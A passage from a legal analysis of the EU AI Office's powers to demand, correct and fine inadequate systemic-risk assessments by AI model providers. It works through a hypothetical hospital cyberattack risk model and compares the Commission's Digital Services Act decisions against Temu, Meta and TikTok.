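The provider's answer starts from the wording. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but a list that names two articles is not unclear. They also tend to be cautious about extending a power when disobedience can lead to a fine. And the legislators have since had a chance to correct the list. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they created new enforcement powers over certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can order the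 companies responsible to comply with "the relevant provisions of this Regulation". The legislators evidently knew how to write a general power of this kind, but they left Article 93 unchanged. (The AI Office can't use Article 75c for risk modelling, because Article 55 imposes that duty for the model, not for the chatbot.)

This last point is weaker than it looks, because the amendments dealt mainly with AI systems and the legislators may not have looked closely at Article 93. But the literal reading is also reasonable. Under it, the Commission can still fine a provider that breaches Article 55, and it can order mitigation once an evaluation reveals a serious risk. The legislators might well have wanted the Commission to test a model before telling its provider how to handle systemic risks.

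On balance, the provider has the better argument. If the Commission still requested a new risk model under the first item, the provider would be unwise to ignore the request. It would normally have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the request. If it missed that deadline, it might no longer be able to contest the request if the Commission later sought to fine it.

### Mitigation, withdrawal and commitments

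A new risk model isn't itself a mitigation measure, because it doesn't make an attack on a hospital less likely. Article 55 also treats assessing and mitigating risks as separate activities. But a request for mitigation can lead to a better risk model. Suppose the AI Office evaluates the model in the hospital example and finds that the chance of building a working attack is 0.25, not 0.1. The expected loss is then EUR 37.5 million a year, above the provider's limit of EUR 30 million. The Commission could request stronger safeguards and ask the provider to show, with an updated risk model, that the safeguards had brought the expected loss within the limit.

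This takes time, because the AI Office first has to meet the conditions for an evaluation and then carry it out. If the evaluators confirmed the figure of 0.1 and found nothing else alarming, the Commission couldn't request any mitigation, even if the provider had guessed how many attacks there would be and how much each would cost.

Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, except that the measure must be "necessary and appropriate". This probably doesn't let the Commission demand a new risk model, or restrict the AI model until the provider produces one, although the Commission might make the appealing argument that a power to take a model off the market includes milder measures. The legislators required a serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can request mitigation, so they can hardly have wanted it to recall a model merely because some explanations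 were missing. A provider that earns EUR 1.2 billion a year from its model in the EU would lose EUR 100 million for every month off the market, perhaps because of a few missing paragraphs that its staff could write in a week.

The provider can also avoid a dispute by offering commitments. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider then offers to implement mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A promise only to redo a risk model doesn't seem to qualify, again because it isn't mitigation. For AI systems, by contrast, Article 75b allows commitments "to ensure compliance" in general.

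But a provider could combine the two. For example, it could commit to reducing the chance of getting past its safeguards from 0.3 to 0.15 and to measuring this every six months. Even if the chance of building a working attack were as high as 0.4, the expected loss would then be EUR 30 million, just within the limit:

200 × 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.05 × EUR 50 million = EUR 30 million

The AI Office and the provider would no longer have to agree on whether the true chance was 0.1 or 0.4, which may be better than arguing at length about a trial with 20 people.

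It is less clear whether the European Commission can fine a model provider for breaking its commitment. Article 75c expressly allows such fines for AI systems, but Article 101, which covers models, does not list a broken commitment as a ground. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93, but the provider offered the commitment without a request. The Commission can at least reopen the case under its procedural regulation, Regulation 2026/1755.

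The AI Office will probably not need these powers in most cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". In these dialogues, a provider can agree to redo its risk model without anyone having to decide what Article 93 covers. The provider has a good reason to agree, because the Commission can still fine it for breaching Article 55.

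### The grounds for a fine

The gap in Article 93 doesn't affect fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that has infringed "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", which must include Article 55. The Commission doesn't have to request a measure first. There are four grounds in all:

| Ground | What the Commission has to prove | Example in the hospital case |
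|---|---|---|
| Infringing the Act | The provider's assessment was inadequate under Article 55 | The provider never considered how criminals might use the model |
| Not answering an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | What was missing or wrong | The provider reports the trial that gave 0.1 and conceals another that gave 0.25 |
| Not carrying out a requested measure | The request was lawful and the provider didn't comply | The provider leaves its safeguards unchanged after an evaluation has shown them to be too weak |
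| Not giving access for an evaluation | The request was lawful and the provider didn't comply | The provider won't let evaluators test the safeguards |

The Commission also has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the CJEU interpreted the same requirement in the GDPR and held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. Never having heard of Article 55 is therefore no defence, but a provider that chose a serious method in good faith has a much stronger case that it was not negligent.

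A warning from the AI Office makes negligence much easier to prove. For example, in March the Office might question the figure of 200 attempts, and the provider might then repeat it without comment in its September report. Internal emails in which the provider's staff question the figure would have the same effect.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. A company with EUR 20 billion in turnover could pay up to EUR 600 million, while a start-up with EUR 100 million could pay up to EUR 15 million, which is 15 percent of its turnover. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate.

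The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds, so a provider can be fined as much for a misleading answer about its risk model as for not having one. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or EUR 7.5 million, for providers that don't comply with information requests or deny access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

An incomplete answer is also much easier to prove than a breach of Article 55. The Commission only needs the document that the provider left out, whereas to show that an assessment breached Article 55, it may have to argue about what experts expect of a risk model.

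A provider could argue that a mistake in its Model Report doesn't count as incorrect information under Article 101. The article lists incorrect information in the same point as failing to comply with a request under Article 91, and signatories send in their Model Reports without such a request. The AI Office can easily avoid this problem by formally requesting the report, or by asking the provider to confirm under Article 91 that it is correct and complete.

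The Commission can't impose a penalty for each day that a provider fails to correct its risk model. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in the rule on setting the amount, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to impose one. The AI Office does have this power for the AI systems it supervises. The Commission can put pressure on a provider that refuses to correct its model only because the duration of the infringement affects the fine, and because it could impose another fine if the infringement continued.

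### From the opening of a case to the courts

Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure for fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can open proceedings on its own initiative or after a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. For example, a company that sells hospital software based on the model might complain that the provider can't explain its assessment of cyber risks.

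Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and the evidence must show, at first sight, an infringement of the Act. These measures aren't restricted to Articles 53 and 54, so they could cover a breach of Article 55. A poor risk model alone would rarely be urgent, but it might be if criminals were already using the AI model against hospitals.

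A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. That power appears in the Commission's implementing regulation but not in the Act's articles on these models. The Act lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but ordering a product off the market looks more like a new power than a detailed arrangement. In EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the legislators themselves provided for interim measures.

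The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply. The draft of March 2026 allowed only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply may not exceed 50 pages, or nearly 40,000 words, but annexes that serve purely as evidence don't count, so a provider could attach its whole risk model. The provider can request an extension before the deadline expires, but the Commission doesn't have to grant it.

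In three weeks, a provider can easily recalculate an expected loss with different figures, but it can't repeat a trial with 200 people. Any evidence it produces at this stage also comes after the model's release, so it can't show that the provider assessed the risk properly beforehand. It may show that the omission did little harm, which should reduce the fine.

The provider gets access to the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not share it with the provider's staff. If the Commission argued in a case about risk modelling that other providers used better methods, the evidence would be in those providers' confidential Model Reports. The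 provider's own risk modellers couldn't read those reports in full, so it would need to hire an outside expert who could judge them.

The provider cannot see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, although the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. The provider might therefore never find out if a panel member privately doubted the Commission's view of the state of the art.

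The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing infringement, this period starts when the infringement ends, and a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts it. For example, if a provider corrects an inadequate risk assessment on 1 September 2028, the Commission has until 1 September 2033 to fine it. A request for information on 1 June 2031 would move the deadline to 1 June 2036. However many times the period restarts, it ends by 1 September 2038, plus any time the case spends before the courts. A provider that corrected its assessment before 2 August 2026 is unlikely to be fined for the earlier inadequacy, because the Commission's guidelines announce fines for providers that were not fully compliant on that date.

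The provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act and have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can set the amount themselves and may increase it. They would probably defer to the Commission on whether a risk model was adequate, as they did to the EU institutions in the *Pfizer* case on antibiotics, unless the provider could show that the Commission had ignored evidence or given poor reasons.

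### No pathways at all

Suppose a signatory's Model Report on cyber offence contains only test scores and the sentence "We consider the risk low." It doesn't describe any way the model could lead to harm.

The Commission can fine this provider for infringing Article 55. The AI Office should first ask whether the provider has any other analysis, because Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks but doesn't mention reporting the assessment. If the provider has none, the Commission must still prove that cyber offence was a possible systemic risk of this model, which the test scores may show. It must also argue that nobody can assess risks "including their sources", as the Act requires, without asking how the harm would come about. It doesn't have to establish which methods are state of the art, because the provider used none. Negligence should be easy to prove, because the provider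 had promised to model this risk.

The provider's best defence is that its AI model is too weak to pose a serious risk, in which case a simple risk-modelling method is enough under the Code. This defence fails if the AI model's test scores show real hacking ability.

A non-signatory has a better defence, because it never promised to model pathways and can point out that large developers have published capability thresholds with hardly any pathways in them. It would still have to justify where it set its threshold, which would be hard to do without some idea of how an attack would happen.

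A temporary restriction would also be easiest to justify in this case, if the model is very capable and the provider can't say anything about how people might misuse it.

### Pathways with hidden assumptions

Another provider describes the pathway from the attempt to the hospital and reports an expected loss of EUR 15 million a year. It doesn't give the figures it used to calculate this loss or their sources.

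The obvious tool is an information request. If the provider answers fully, the AI Office has what it wanted and may have nothing to punish. If the provider withholds an assumption, the Commission can fine it for incomplete information. To do so, the Commission must prove that the request covered the assumption, that the provider knew or should have known this, and that the answer left it out. The AI Office should therefore ask for "every input to the estimate of EUR 15 million and the evidence for it" rather than "further details of your methodology".

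A fine for infringing Article 55 is harder to justify, because the Commission has to show that the assessment itself was inadequate, not just the report on it. The provider's answers may contain the evidence. Suppose the provider admits that it guessed the figure of 200 attempts a year, although its own monitoring of an earlier model had recorded 700. With 700 attempts, the expected loss is EUR 52.5 million, well above the limit. The provider had better information and didn't use it, which is a failure of assessment under any method.

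The provider's best defence is that the Code's express clause on assumptions is narrow, so it had no duty to volunteer every figure. This argument has some credibility if the provider answers promptly when asked. The provider can't use trade secrets as a defence, because the Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential.

### A sound risk model without a sensitivity analysis

The hardest case for the Commission is a provider that sets out its pathways, its five figures and the evidence for each, but has never checked what would happen if a figure were wrong.

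The Commission has no clear power to order a sensitivity analysis, although the AI Office can raise the matter in a dialogue or do the analysis itself. To fine a provider, the Commission has to prove both that the analysis is missing and that, without it, the provider had no adequate basis for concluding that the risk was acceptable.

Whether it can do so depends on the evidence behind the figures. If two of 20 people in the provider's trial built a working attack, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true chance (roughly, the range of values that fit the result) runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. At 0.32, the expected loss is EUR 48 million. The trial therefore did not rule out a risk far above the limit. A provider that didn't notice this has not assessed the risk properly, and the Commission would have a reasonable case, particularly if the safety margin was too small to cover the difference.

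If 20 of 200 people succeeded, the interval runs only from about 0.06 to 0.15. At 0.15, the expected loss is EUR 22.5 million. Even if the safeguards were also as weak as the provider feared, with a 0.4 chance of getting past them, the expected loss would be EUR 30 million, still within the limit. The provider left out the same analysis, but its conclusion holds. It could run these numbers within the 21 days and attach them to its reply, and the Commission would then have little reason to penalise it.

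The provider's best defence in both versions is that nobody told it to do the analysis and that researchers haven't agreed on what form it should take. This defence would probably protect a provider that used pessimistic figures or stated the point at which its conclusion would change. It would be much less convincing if the AI Office had written to the provider to ask what happens at 0.2 and the provider had released its next model without finding out.

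## How the Commission has judged weak risk assessments by online platforms

The Commission has been judging online platforms' assessments of systemic risk under the Digital Services Act (DSA) for several years, but it has not yet decided a case about an AI provider's risk model. Henna Virkkunen, who confirmed the AI Office's first requests for information, also speaks for the Commission on the DSA cases, so they are the best available evidence of how it might treat a weak risk model.

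### What platforms have to do

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them, at least once a year, to "diligently" identify, analyse and assess systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. The assessment must be specific to the service and consider how severe and probable each risk is. It must also consider certain features of the service, including the recommender systems that choose what users see. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Under Article 37, they must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

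Like the AI Act, the DSA doesn't prescribe a method for assessing systemic risks.

### Temu relied on the wrong data

The Commission opened proceedings in October 2024 against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace with 93.7 million monthly users in the EU by mid-2025, and preliminarily found it in breach of the Digital Services Act in July 2025. The Commission considered Temu's risk assessment "inaccurate and relying on general industry information" instead of details about Temu's own marketplace (Fortune, 2025). Shoppers working for the Commission had found that consumers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

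Ten months later the Commission fined Temu EUR 200 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the 2024 assessment. Temu had used general information about online shopping when it could have used public reports and tests of its own products. It had seriously underestimated how often consumers would encounter illegal goods. It also hadn't properly assessed how its recommender systems, or the influencers who promote its products, could spread those goods.

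For the second point, the Commission collected its own evidence. An independent testing organisation bought products on its behalf, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities supported these findings. A test of selected chargers and toys can't establish what share of all the goods on Temu is illegal, but the Commission only had to show that Temu's estimate was much too low.

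Temu called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir (2026), for *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, that the decision concerned its first assessment and didn't reflect its current systems. That defence did not prevent a large fine, and the Commission described a failure to assess risks properly as a "particularly serious" infringement. AI providers, whose first Model Reports are also recent, can't count on the same defence either.

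The DSA also required Temu to submit an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce them. Temu will also examine how sellers might deliberately use its features to promote illegal goods. The announced measures include no particular technique for assessing risk, even though the Commission had just found the old assessment inadequate and could have rejected the plan.

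Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so it could arrive as late as February 2027, about 28 months after the assessment that led to the fine. An AI provider that updated its Model Report every six months would have sent the AI Office four more reports in that time.

In November the Commission issued another preliminary finding, this time on Temu's measures against illegal products. Temu had itself classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but didn't prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). So the Commission can use a company's own risk assessment against it. This gives companies a reason to keep their assessments vague, although a vague earlier assessment cost Temu EUR 200 million.

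### Meta and TikTok left out what they could have known

In 2026 the Commission also criticised risk assessments by Meta and TikTok. All four findings are preliminary, so the companies may still change the Commission's mind.

| Case | Main objection to the assessment | What the Commission wants changed in it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, children under 13 (April) | It contradicted the evidence and was "incomplete and arbitrary" | The methodology |
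| Meta, addictive design (July) | It ignored design features and available data | Nothing specific; the proposals concern the design |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" (November) | It didn't adequately cover how the recommender system creates the risk | No final decision yet |
| Meta, scam advertisements (December) | It didn't properly assess severity and probability | Use of the best available evidence on scammers' tactics |

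The Commission came closest to objecting to a method in its preliminary April finding. Meta's terms bar children under 13 from Instagram and Facebook, but evidence from across the EU indicated that roughly 10 to 12 percent of them used one or both services. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta must change its methodology so that it can evaluate which risks arise on its services in the EU and "how they manifest". This is close to the Code's idea of a pathway. The Commission told Meta what the new methodology had to achieve but didn't choose one.

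In the July case, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors used its services at night. It also found that Meta's risk assessment had left out infinite scroll and autoplay, which keep showing users new content automatically. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) suggests switching both off by default, which would cost a company much more than rewriting a report.

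The finding on scam advertisements is the most detailed about what an assessment should contain. Scammers use AI-generated or manipulated content that seems to show a public figure making money from an investment. Users who click land on a fraudulent page, where they may enter payment details. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed such tactics, although scammers used them repeatedly. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. An AI provider would invite the same criticism if it kept reporting a 0.1 chance of building a working attack while its models became much better at hacking.

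AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, is a less clear example. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from it on several matters. On the same day, the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had failed to assess and mitigate the risks of illegal products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. AliExpress has since been fined EUR 550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, almost three times Temu's fine. Because the preliminary finding covered mitigation as well as assessment, the amount doesn't show how large a fine for a weak assessment alone would be.

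### Published assessments are hard to check and compare

In its 2025 report, TikTok gave a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a category that includes extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos and comparing oneself with others. It rated severity as medium-high, probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found it difficult to reconstruct how TikTok had assessed the harm from repeated similar videos, for either minors or adults. An AI provider would create the same problem if it gave "cyber offence" one rating covering everything from phishing emails to attacks on hospitals.

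Isola also found that TikTok's evidence for one safeguard didn't match what the safeguard was meant to do. TikTok tries to avoid recommending too many videos in a row on themes such as sadness, even if each video complies with its rules. But it supported the "medium" rating with data on videos it had removed for breaking the rules. Those data don't show whether users still get several sad videos in a row. In the hospital example, a provider would make a similar mistake if it justified its 0.3 estimate for the chance of getting past the safeguards by counting the accounts it had banned.

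Comparing companies is even harder. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the reports as long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir compared 12 services on four topics for the news site Tech Policy Press, using a searchable library of the reports. The search matches exact words, so it can miss passages where a company uses its own terms. TikTok, for example, calls the videos in a rabbit hole "Concentrated Content".

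Scott and Jahangir did find one improvement. Most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which they hadn't done in the previous year's reports. Within about a year, this common reference point seems to have made the reports easier to compare. But guidelines for estimating the probability of a rare disaster would be harder to write than guidelines for protecting minors.

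Auditors can also challenge a company's reasoning. Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had given Pornhub the same rating a year earlier, so an audit may change little unless the regulator acts on it.

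### How far the comparison holds

The two laws resemble each other, but the DSA gives the Commission more to work with.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must assess | Systemic risks specific to its service, including their severity and probability | Possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources |
| Features it must consider | A list, including recommender systems and content moderation | No list |
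| Outside check | Yearly audit, which covers the risk assessment | No audit; under the Code, outside evaluators test the AI model |
| What the public can read | The assessments and audit reports, without confidential parts | Under the Code, summaries where necessary |
| Correcting a weak assessment | Action plan, with periodic penalties if the company doesn't comply | No clear power to order a new risk model, and no periodic penalties |
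| Maximum fine | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |

Some of the differences in wording matter less than they seem. Article 55 doesn't mention severity or probability, but the AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the two. The AI Office can therefore argue, as the Commission did in the scam case, that a company that has considered neither has not assessed the risk.

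The AI Act also doesn't explicitly require an assessment to be specific to the model. But Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their own models, and general information can't replace those tests. A provider that took its 0.1 probability of someone building a working attack from an industry report on AI and cybercrime would be in much the same position as Temu.

Strong safeguards probably would not make up for a poor risk assessment under the AI Act, though they should reduce the fine. A provider might argue that the Commission could fine Temu for its assessment alone because the DSA puts assessment and mitigation in separate articles, whereas Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act combines them in a single point. This argument is not very convincing, because Article 55(1)(b) still requires the provider to do both.

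The lack of a list of features is a more serious gap, but the Temu decision helps here too. The DSA's list includes recommender systems but not programmes that pay influencers for sales. The Commission still faulted Temu for failing to assess its programme as part of the service's design. Catalina Goanta, a researcher at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that this was the first time the Commission had recognised influencer marketing as a risk factor in this sense. The AI Office could fault a provider for ignoring an important pathway to harm that the law doesn't name, such as theft of the model.

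The largest difference is in the evidence. Suppose Temu had estimated that 1 percent of its chargers were unsafe, and testers bought 50 at random and found ten unsafe ones (these figures are invented). If the estimate were right, the probability of finding at least ten would be less than one in a billion, so a few weeks of test purchases would have been enough to refute it.

The AI Office can't do this with the estimate of 0.3 successful hospital attacks a year. One successful attack in the first year would not refute the estimate. Two would be much stronger evidence against it, since the chance of two or more is only about 4 percent if attacks are independent. But by then two hospitals would have lost their computer networks, which risk modelling is meant to prevent.

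Some inputs are easier to check. A provider can count attempts at misuse, much as Meta can count the hours that minors spend on Instagram at night. If the provider's estimate ignores its own monitoring data, the Commission can raise the same objection it raised against Meta. Providers have far fewer observations of loss of control over AI to compare with their estimates.

For such risks, the TikTok finding is a better guide than the Temu decision. The Commission objected that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how its recommender system could lead users from one video to a harmful series of videos. The Commission can make this objection without knowing how many people were harmed, because the fault is the missing analysis of how the harm arises. An AI provider that reports a low risk of losing control over its model, but doesn't explain how it could lose control, is open to the same objection.
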